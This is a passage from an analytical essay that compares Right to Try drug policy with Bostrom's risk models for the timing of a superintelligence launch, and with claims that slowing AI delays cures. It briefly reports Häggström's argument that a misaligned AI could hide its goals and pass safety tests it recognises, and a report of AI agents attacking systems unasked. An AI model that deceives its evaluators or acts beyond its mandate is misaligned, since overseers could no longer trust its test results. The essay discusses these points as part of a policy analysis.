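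The Tarvex figures show that this can be more than an excuse. Suppose Tarvex works, and that supplying 50 people outside the trials would delay its approval by a month. Those 50 patients would gain a total of 300 months of life, but about 830 others would go without the drug because of the delay and lose about 5,000 months. Supplying patients outside the trials could easily cause such a delay at a small company with few staff. It probably would not at a large company such as Pfizer, where the reason is therefore weaker.

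Congress tried to address two other worries, lawsuits and bad outcome data. But in a 2019 GAO survey of 29 manufacturers, 13 of the 19 that would consider individual requests required a regulator to review them. Johnson & Johnson's policy requires FDA oversight because the agency may know of safety data that nobody else has. Bateman-House adds that a company seeking FDA approval gains nothing by going around the agency.

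Supporters of Right to Try assumed that the FDA and the companies wanted different things. But the FDA can refuse to approve a drug for general sale, so a company has a strong reason to keep the agency's goodwill when a single patient asks for the drug. Doctors also have reasons to be careful. Singer (2026), in *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, recalls that in 2019 a patient named in the law's title still could not get treatment because companies declined to provide it.

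### Singer's proposal

Singer supported the 2018 Right to Try law but now thinks it failed because it left the FDA in control of final approval. He would remove the agency's power to block access. Independent public or private organisations would publish competing assessments of a treatment's safety and effectiveness, and patients would decide with their doctors whether to use it. Manufacturers, doctors and hospitals could still refuse to provide it.

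Singer's diagnosis fits the evidence, and his remedy would weaken one reason companies refuse, because a company could not lose an approval it no longer needed. But companies run large trials mainly to win that approval, and the certifiers would need the results to have anything to assess. He does not explain what would make a company finish those trials. The remedy would also do nothing about small supplies and overstretched staff. A company might make more of an untested drug if it could sell it at a profit, but then dying patients would pay for a drug whose maker, like Makena's, had little reason to find out whether it worked.

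### Treatments made for one patient

The 2018 law does not help patients whose treatment is made for them alone. A drug must have finished Phase 1 to qualify, and nobody can run a Phase 1 trial of a therapy that corrects one child's mutation. The Goldwater Institute has therefore written a second model law. New Hampshire's governor signed a law of this kind on 20 August 2025, according to the City of Rochester's *Governor Ayotte Signs Law Expanding Right to Try in New Hampshire* (2025). In May 2026, Oklahoma became the 18th state to enact one, according to the institute's *Oklahoma Signs Right to Try 2.0 Into Law* (2026).

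Ron Johnson's *Sen. Johnson Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (2026) announced a federal version on 8 June, with a companion bill in the House. The legislation would cover people with life-threatening or severely debilitating conditions who have considered all approved treatments and have a doctor's recommendation. Nobody would have to take part, and manufacturers could recover their direct costs but make no profit.

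Naomi Lopez Bauman, now writing as Naomi Lopez, argued for a Kentucky law in July. *Statement on the Right to Try for Individualized Treatments* (Lopez, 2026) tells of Keira Riley, whose family took her abroad for a gene therapy against a fatal inherited brain disease. Keira is now a healthy six-year-old, while her older sister, diagnosed too late for treatment, is in hospice care. The story is a strong argument against delay, but the therapy was for all children with Keira's disease, so a child with a unique mutation would be a better example of individualized treatment. Lopez says that the proposed law keeps review by an ethics board, a protection that the 2018 law dropped.

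The objection about trials is much weaker for a treatment made for one person, because there is nobody else to recruit. The objection about information is stronger, because not even 20 volunteers have taken the treatment before. If it edits the patient's genes, she also cannot stop it once she has received it, just as the boys who received Elevidys could not.

Some states have gone further. According to Science-Based Medicine, a site critical of the movement, Montana's law in principle opens unapproved drugs to anyone who gives informed consent and can pay, including healthy people hoping to live longer. Goldwater's original argument, that some people have no time to wait for proof, does not apply to healthy people.

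In February 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a non-binding draft on treatments aimed at the known genetic cause of a disease. The draft creates no new approval route and leaves the legal standard in place, according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* (2026), a law firm's summary. In some cases, though, one well-controlled study with supporting evidence could be enough for approval. RAPS reported that Tracy Beth Høeg, acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency could study several diseases together in one trial when their treatments use similar methods. Results from one child could then help doctors judge the chance that a similar treatment will work in the next. When one family makes a private agreement with one manufacturer, the result helps later patients only if somebody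 collects and publishes it.

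## Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery

The Right to Try campaign argued that a dying person may reasonably accept a danger that a regulator would refuse on the public's behalf. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar argument about everyone alive. He warned in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI far more capable than people might destroy humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people should launch such an AI anyway, given that it might also cure ageing.

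### The patient and the operation

Bostrom objects to the comparison critics often make between AI development and Russian roulette. People can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, he argues, but they are not safe now, even without advanced AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical change in medicine everyone else will die within decades. Bostrom makes the same point about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI. He replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

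Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease, and superintelligence to bypass surgery. Without the surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The patient may well die on the operating table, but if the operation works, many years of better health follow. The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying first. If superintelligence goes wrong, everyone dies, and if it goes well, it brings medicine that restores old people to youthful health.

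In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might be born in the future and on which human extinction is a far greater loss. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In comments on the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it is worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view.

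### The go/no-go rule

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's risk of dying falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy whenever

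(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means whenever x is below 97%. This is the approve-now rule for Tarvex with different numbers. The gain B is 1,360 years and the loss H is 40, so the launch needs only a 40 ÷ 1,400, or 2.9%, chance of going well.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit of 20 extra years, which might be all that people gain if ageing proves incurable. Life expectancy after success is then 60 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%. If he also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, this limit rises to 66.7%, and the limit for the larger benefit rises to 98.6%.

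Both calculations assume that a launch will deliver the promised gain if it does not kill everyone. The drug record gives reason to doubt such promises, since only 43% of the cancer drug uses that researchers followed for more than five years had a confirmed benefit. Suppose superintelligence had the same 43% chance of delivering, and people lived their usual 40 more years if it failed. The expected remaining life after a launch that spares everyone is then 0.43 × 1,400 + 0.57 × 40, or about 625 years, and the limit on x is 1 − 40 ÷ 625, or 94%.

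| Chance that a launch that spares everyone delivers the gain | Highest acceptable risk if the gain is 1,360 years | Highest acceptable risk if the gain is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 43% | 94% | 18% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |

Doubts about the benefit cut the acceptable risk almost in proportion when the promised gain is 20 years, but when it is 1,360 years they hardly matter until they are extreme. With the larger gain, someone who learned that the cure for ageing was ten times less likely than they had thought would still accept a 77% chance that everyone dies. Evidence about the danger matters just as little, because the decision is the same whether the risk is 5% or 90%. Living people can lose at most the 40 years they have left, so a large enough promised gain will outweigh that loss whatever the evidence shows.

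A drug company could not use this reasoning at the FDA. The gain from Tarvex is a few months, which researchers can measure in a trial. Bostrom's 1,400 years is a sound calculation of how long people would live if ageing stopped, and he calls it conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But the calculation is not evidence that AI would stop ageing.

The loss in the model may also be too large or too small. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so a launch may be less dangerous than the chance of such goals suggests. A LessWrong commenter suggested that the people who control a superintelligence might instead keep everyone else in permanent servitude. For people who would rather die than live that way, the loss would be greater than 40 years.

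The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Economists often discount the future, counting each later year slightly less. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are equivalent to about 33, and 40 years to about 18. The limit then falls to 44%, or to 25% if the benefit has only a 43% chance of arriving. Someone who discounts the future therefore has good reason to ask how strong the evidence for the benefit is.

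### How long to wait

A patient can postpone an operation, so Bostrom's next model lets the launch wait while researchers make it safer. Until the launch, 2.5% of people die each year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years. Research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction g each year. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r = −ln(1 − g). The waiting time that gives living people the most expected years is

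(1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose a superintelligence launched today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by 10% a year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of a very long life, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of a very long life by about two points. The two effects almost cancel, and the best wait is 8.1 months, after which the launch has an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

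*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* repeats the calculation under many assumptions. The last column below discounts the future, assumes life is twice as good after a launch, and gives each extra year less value than the one before. Bostrom includes the third adjustment because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

| Risk if launched today | Yearly cut in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting | Best wait, all three adjustments |
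|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 0% | None | Never launch | None |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 14.1 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if research reduces the risk very quickly, and if research barely reduces it, people die during the wait for little benefit.

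At a 50% risk with no safety progress, launching immediately is best without discounting. With discounting, it is best never to launch, because 50% is above the 44% limit. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72% and launching immediately is best again. Each assumption is reasonable, and the AI is the same in all three cases. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. One of them is a misprint. A commenter who recalculated the undiscounted table found that the wait for a 95% risk and 1% yearly progress should be about 31.4 years, not 14.3, and the formula confirms this.

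The assumed death rate matters more than the misprint. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the people alive. The model's yearly rate of 2.5% is more than three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Replacing 2.5% with the current rate raises the best wait, at a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate will rise as today's population ages, but the best wait is still clearly a matter of years. The short waits in Bostrom's tables therefore come partly from overstating how many people die during the wait.

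Bostrom's models also assume that mortality falls as soon as a launch succeeds, although he expects medical advances from slightly weaker AI to take years to pass trials and reach patients worldwide.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's best-known conclusion comes from a model with two stages. The first lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the second is a deliberate pause between building the system and deploying it widely. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what people can, though he chooses not to define the term. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers could study the real system instead of weaker predecessors, test it in confinement, and use it to help with the work. Progress would then slow as the easy problems ran out. In his scenarios, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months,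 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

With these rates, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and research cuts it by 5% a year until AGI arrives, the best pause is 9.4 months. If the risk instead starts at 95%, the best pause is five years.

In the model, it is also better to reach AGI sooner, because a year of research achieves most just after AGI exists. Suppose AGI would normally take 20 years, the starting risk is 50%, and research cuts it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan is to pause for 11 months once AGI exists, then launch at a risk of about 10%. If developers could build AGI immediately, the best plan would be to do so and launch after 1.3 years, at a risk of about 26%. The much higher risk is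 worth taking in the model because 39% of the people now alive would otherwise die during the 20 years. At the real death rate, the share would be closer to 15% or 20%, so the case for hurrying is weaker than in the model.

Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on researchers learning much more from the finished system than from earlier ones, and he offers plausible reasons to expect this but no data. It also requires someone to stop just when a very valuable product is ready. Drug companies' record on this is discouraging, since several let their confirmatory trials stall once they could sell the drug. Bostrom also expects competition to limit any pause, because a leading developer could pause only until a competitor caught up, and he puts current leads at a few months.

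He is also wary of government-imposed pauses. They could push development into secret or military programmes, or towards less careful countries. Computer hardware could keep improving during a pause, which would make progress dangerously abrupt afterwards. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He thinks a short, agreed halt to large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle, might avoid some of these problems if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI. His formulas include none of these risks, and he gives no estimate of how likely they are.

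### What safety tests add

In the models described so far, the risk is known. In another model, Bostrom assumes that the risk when AGI arrives could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, and that developers learn about it from tests. They run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails a given test 30% of the time. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, but a system that keeps failing is probably very dangerous.

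The developers then need a policy for responding to the results, because the best launch date depends on them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. Without tests, the best fixed pause is 1.5 years and the average risk at launch is 15.1%. With tests, the average pause is 3 years and the risk is 11.5%. In another scenario, AGI is available immediately. Tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, but the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9% because developers launch sooner when the results are good. Tests improve the outcome in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6% on Bostrom's measure of value. He attributes these small gains to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and crude.

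Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. The FDA widened its approval of Elevidys after the confirmatory trial had missed its main goal, which shows that a regulator can fail to do this even when it has asked for the trial.

His model also assumes that the system cannot influence the result of a test. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, gives a reason to doubt this in *Full speed ahead!*. He criticises Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for claiming that everyone in the field would know if a company had built a superintelligence. Häggström argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might hide both its abilities and its goals, and that there is growing evidence that present systems have the awareness this would require. A dangerous system that could recognise a test would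 pass it, so developers would learn almost nothing from a pass. Drug trials have many flaws, but not this problem, because a tumour can't deliberately mislead a doctor.

### Who agrees to the operation

A surgeon may perform an operation that has an even chance of killing the patient if the patient understands the danger and agrees. Operating on someone who has refused would be wrong even if the operation was likely to help.

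Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper, and calls this a sign of an elitist outlook. He thinks a launch should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, but not of everyone, since that would amount to a ban. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued on LessWrong that Bostrom uses the surgery comparison but leaves out the patient's wishes, and gives the decision to a planner who adds up welfare.

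Bostrom replied to Kulveit that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that calculating the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so people who want to influence it need to know which way to push. This defends the calculation well but the comparison with surgery less well, because people accept dangerous surgery largely because patients choose it.

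The patients in this case also have different interests. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. Under the go/no-go rule, a person with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, but a person with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, and that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. But a launch exposes everybody to the same risk, whereas Right to Try lets each patient decide whether to take an experimental drug.

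The consent argument for Right to Try does not cover risks to third parties, and launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Even Häggström's majority vote would fall well short of medical consent, because the majority would be accepting the risk of death on behalf of the minority.

Refusing to launch also affects people who never agreed to it, including a 75-year-old who would gladly take the risk, so no policy on superintelligence can have everyone's consent. The objection therefore depends on whether exposing people to a danger they have refused is worse than withholding something that might save them. Medicine generally treats it as worse. Doctors may not give an experimental drug to a competent patient who refuses it, but a company may decline to supply one to a patient who begs for it. A defender of Bostrom's calculation would have to explain why superintelligence should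 be an exception.

### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A LessWrong commenter considered a launch that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people but let the other three live for 1,400 years each. Those three would have 4,200 years between them, compared with 4,000 for all 100 people without the launch. Adding up life-years would therefore justify the deaths of 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the remaining 3%, which almost everyone would find monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think a 97% chance of killing everybody is even worse, because the survivors of a launch that kills 97% of people could have descendants.

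Bostrom answered that the go/no-go model shows only that living people would gain life expectancy by taking a 97% risk, not that the risk is acceptable. His later models allow for diminishing value and other complications. He also said there may be reasons to distinguish between killing people chosen by lottery and letting technology advance, even when the expected outcomes are the same. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

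The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is real, but it helps Bostrom less than it seems to, because a developer who deploys a system believing it has an 18.6% chance of killing everyone is acting, not merely allowing something to happen. The point about equality favours a gamble in which everybody lives or everybody dies, but someone who dislikes inequality need not think that everyone dying is better than some people dying. The objection also applies to the later models, in which, as the commenter noted, the best time to launch often comes while the risk is still high. With a starting risk of 50% and 5% yearly progress, the best launch in the undiscounted model comes when the risk is about 32%, and the same reasoning would then justify killing about a third of humanity to benefit the rest.

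Medicine does accept some deaths from side effects so that more patients can live. But each patient takes the drug hoping to benefit from it. Regulators also consider the alternatives for each kind of patient before they approve a drug, not only the total years of life gained and lost.

### What people want besides more years

In the models, people want only to live for as many good years as possible. Kulveit objects that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks it would be paternalistic to dismiss that reluctance as confused and launch anyway. In his view, no paternalism could justify a gamble with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

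Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while the grandchildren may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. He suggests that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He told Kulveit that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis he had put off, on how to minimise the risk of extinction.

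Bostrom leaves out one of the main reasons living people have for caution, which is the wish for humanity to continue. People who have that wish have it now, so it should count even on the person-affecting view, under which only existing people matter. Bostrom ignores such wishes because he measures a person's interests mainly by the length and quality of that person's own life.

People may also have other treatments to consider. Bostrom accepts that an effective anti-ageing therapy developed without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. The FDA must consider existing treatments before it grants accelerated approval, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely an anti-ageing therapy of this kind is. When a commenter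 pressed him on this, he gave no numbers and referred to remarks elsewhere in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine had been slow.

### Whose lives count

Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom leaves out future generations, because Bostrom's earlier work is a foundation of longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. On that view, almost any delay that made superintelligence safer would be worth the deaths in the meantime.

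Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a deniability clause, saying it lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then disown it by claiming he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom replied to similar criticism on LessWrong that philosophers often work out the consequences of views they do not fully hold, and that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view. This is a fair account of academic practice, and Bostrom states the restriction in his abstract and at the start of his conclusion. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, still objected that the sentence calling surgery "the appropriate analogy" does not include the restriction. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the comparison and the slogan without the limits, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on a widely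 read economics blog, did quote the sentence stating the person-affecting restriction when it introduced the paper in February.

Habryka also imagined earlier generations using the same rule. If they had valued only their own remaining years, they would have risked everything for even a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom defended the person-affecting view as closer to how governments behave, since they spend far more on current citizens than on people who may live in thousands of years. Another commenter noted that birth rates are falling and that survey participants, when asked directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka replied that governments plan many decades ahead for nuclear waste and the climate, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction. The evidence fits this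 last point best, since it shows that people give future generations a low weight, while Bostrom's models give them none.

A low weight is enough to change the answer, because the model's best launch date is barely better than the dates around it. At a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, launching after 8.1 months gives living people about 1,121 expected years each. Launching after three years instead gives them about 1,112, less than 1% fewer, but cuts the risk of extinction from 18.6% to 14.6%.

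A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated that if living people gave up 10% of their expected years for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years in the same case. This would lower the risk to about 6% and still leave them about 1,008 expected years. If they gave up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's undiscounted table.

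## AI-found medicines and how much sooner cures would come

Bostrom's models assume that death rates fall as soon as a superintelligence succeeds. Others argue more modestly that AI will help scientists find cures for ordinary diseases, so anyone who slows it down causes the deaths of patients who fall ill in the meantime. This argument also concerns the harm of delay, but the delay is to a research tool that may or may not lead to a cure.

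### The claim that slowing AI costs lives

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder", according to Fortune (2023). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. A critic in another Fortune (2023) article asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end.

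The following year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei tried to work out how much faster medicine could move. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and directs experiments as well as analysing data. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new method. He thinks these discoveries depend more on insight than on money or lengthy experiments, because the same few researchers keep making them and some could have come much earlier. Biologists, for example, had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

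Amodei therefore guesses that AI could make such discoveries ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10. He doubts AI could make them 100 times as fast, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, replied that speeding up biology this much would require faster experiments and better data. Amodei also lists slow experiments and a lack of good data as limits, so the two seem to disagree mainly about how far intelligence can get around them.

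Amodei still expects AI to bring cures, but he now thinks its development should slow. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeated that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalled that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he also wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

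Dario Amodei still opposes a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes his statement of 30 November that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", a view he holds partly because of AI's benefits. Lifland, a forecaster who wants a pause, thinks the slowdown would have to last many years. Both men accept that patients may wait longer for some cures, so they need to know how much longer.

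### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, is the best case for measuring how much sooner AI could bring cures. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. The disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, steadily and irreversibly destroys lung function in about 5 million people worldwide, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), an account by PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the first trial in patients. The review article *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* lists three approved drugs, all of which only slow the disease.

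Insilico's software picked out TNIK, an enzyme that passes on several of the signals that make cells lay down scar tissue. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, once researchers knew the shape of the site on the enzyme where a drug could attach, the AI generated molecules that would bond there and fill a deep pocket beside it.

*A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, an unsigned web page about the drug, reports that the design work took 18 months and cost about $2.6 million. This is weak evidence, because the page is unsigned and also describes the work as ten times faster than usual, which would make the usual time an implausible 15 years. Even so, design is the stage where AI most probably saved time.

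| Step | Size or length | Sign that AI shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the molecule | About 18 months | Probably |
| Phase 2a, the first trial in patients | 71 patients, up to 12 weeks of treatment | None |
| Phase 3 | 320 patients, 52 weeks of treatment | None |
| First Phase 3 patient to approval | Three to four years expected | None |

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, so late 2029 at the earliest. The unsigned announcement says it took about five years to get from choosing the target to Phase 3. If that is right, testing the finished molecule will have taken six and a half to seven and a half years by the time of approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the American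 or European regulatory pipeline. AI seems to have saved Insilico time at the start and little or none afterwards.

### What the first trial found

In Phase 2a, researchers in China randomly assigned the 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules. All the patients continued their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were rare and included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

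The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath. Over 12 weeks it rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest single dose and fell by 20.3 in those on the placebo, according to another review, *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. A gain is striking in a disease that normally only gets worse, but there were only about 18 patients in each group, so a few unusual people could account for much of the difference. The unsigned page instead gives a fall of 62.3 millilitres for the placebo group, which would make the drug look better still.

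Another drug for the same disease shows how much a 12-week result can mislead. Citeline's *Boehringer Gets The First Phase III Hit In IPF For A Decade* gives the Phase 2 results for nerandomilast, now one of the three approved drugs. After three months, patients who took it had gained between 3 and 6 millilitres, and those on placebo had lost between 59 and 82, depending on whether they also took older medicines. The drug seemed to have stopped the disease. AJMC (2025) reports that in the Phase 3 trial, patients on the higher dose lost 114.7 millilitres in a year and those on placebo lost 183.5, so the drug slowed the decline by a little over a third. The trial's investigators also noted that most trials in this disease over the previous decade had failed.

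A regulator could get rentosertib to patients three or four years sooner by approving it on the Phase 2a data, which is probably much more time than the AI saved. But it would be guessing whether the drug reverses the disease, slows it or does nothing. The Phase 3 trial compares one daily dose with a placebo. Chung (2026), in *AI-designed Drug Rentosertib Advances Into Phase III Trial for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, reports that its main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity, so each patient has to be followed for a year, and using AI to design the drug doesn't shorten that. The trial plans to enrol 320 patients, more than four times as many as in Phase 2a (American Pharmaceutical Review, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*).

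### Benchmark scores and untested ideas

One drug is weak evidence, but there is a general reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. If AI makes it much easier to think of hypotheses and design molecules but no easier to test them, untested ideas will accumulate. The faster experiments McCarty asked for would limit that backlog.

A growing backlog can help, because a laboratory with more ideas than it can test may choose better ones. But if it tests them in the order they arrive, a more capable model makes the queue longer and patients see no benefit.

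Developers publish benchmark scores as soon as a model is ready. One such benchmark, OpenAI's LifeSciBench, consists of 750 tasks written by experts across seven areas of biology. A high score on a test like this is a surrogate endpoint for cures, but a more distant one than tumour shrinkage is for survival, because tumour shrinkage is at least measured in patients. Before a high score can lead to longer lives, a scientist has to use the model, choose a good hypothesis with its help, turn that into a molecule and get the molecule through trials. Rentosertib suggests that AI can help with the early steps and that the later ones still take years.

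Doctors came to trust viral load in HIV because the drugs that lowered it most also prevented the most deaths. Benchmarks would need similar evidence that models with higher scores led to more drugs that passed Phase 3. Not much of that evidence can exist yet, because rentosertib is only now entering its Phase 3 trial. Until it does, a high benchmark score is a reason to expect faster research but a poor basis for estimating how many lives a model will save.

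### Delaying a cure and delaying a tool

Andreessen's word "murder" suggests someone keeping a finished cure from dying people. If a disease kills 10,000 people a year and a cure is ready, withholding it for a year results in 10,000 preventable deaths.

Now suppose the cure doesn't exist yet, and developing it will take two years of laboratory work followed by eight years of trials and review. A new AI model would double the speed of the laboratory work. If the model is available today, the drug arrives in nine years. If the model comes out a year late, the scientists do half of the laboratory work without it in that year and the other half with it in six months, so the drug arrives in nine and a half years. Delaying the model by a year therefore delays the drug by six months.

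| Project | Drug arrives if the model comes now | If the model comes a year late | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting in the laboratory, which AI makes twice as fast | 9 years | 9.5 years | 6 months |
| Starting in the laboratory, which AI makes ten times as fast | 8.2 years | 9.1 years | 11 months |
| Entering trials, which AI does not speed up | 8 years | 8 years | None |
| Entering trials, which AI makes twice as fast | 4 years | 4.5 years | 6 months |
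| A cure that nobody could find without the model, and that takes a year to find with it | 9 years | 10 years | 12 months |

Deploying the model a year later sets a project back by 1 − 1 ÷ k years, where k is how many times faster the model makes the work. With Amodei's tenfold speed-up, any project still in the laboratory would be set back almost 11 months. If the model cut the time needed by only a fifth, k would be 1.25 and the setback would be about two and a half months.

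Delaying an AI model's release sets back drugs already in trials only if the model could speed up the trials too, and this greatly affects the total harm from delay. Suppose one drug project starts every year. If the model doubles only the speed of laboratory work, it saves each drug one year, and delaying its release by a year harms patients about as much as withholding one finished cure for a year. If it also doubles the speed of trials, it saves each drug five years, and the same delay does five times as much harm.

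Most projects also fail. By the Goldwater Institute's figures, at most about a quarter of the drugs that enter Phase 2 reach the market, and a project still in the laboratory has a worse chance. If that chance is 10%, the expected loss from the six-month delay in the first row is 500 lives (0.1 × 5,000), compared with 10,000 for the finished cure. The lower figure is a reason not to call the delay "murder", but the loss isn't trivial, because a general AI model helps with many projects at once. Delaying 20 projects like this one would bring the expected loss back to 10,000 lives.

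A government could limit frontier models without slowing every kind of AI. Rentosertib came from software built for finding drugs, and Amodei's own proof of principle is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which he calls a narrow tool. If the limits left programs like these alone, patients would lose only what frontier models would have added. That could still be a lot if Amodei is right about AI that runs a whole research programme.

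### Whether AI can shorten the trials

So the size of the harm depends heavily on whether a stronger model could shorten trials. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that it could, mainly by finding better drugs. He says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Drugs that work very well get through faster. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough.

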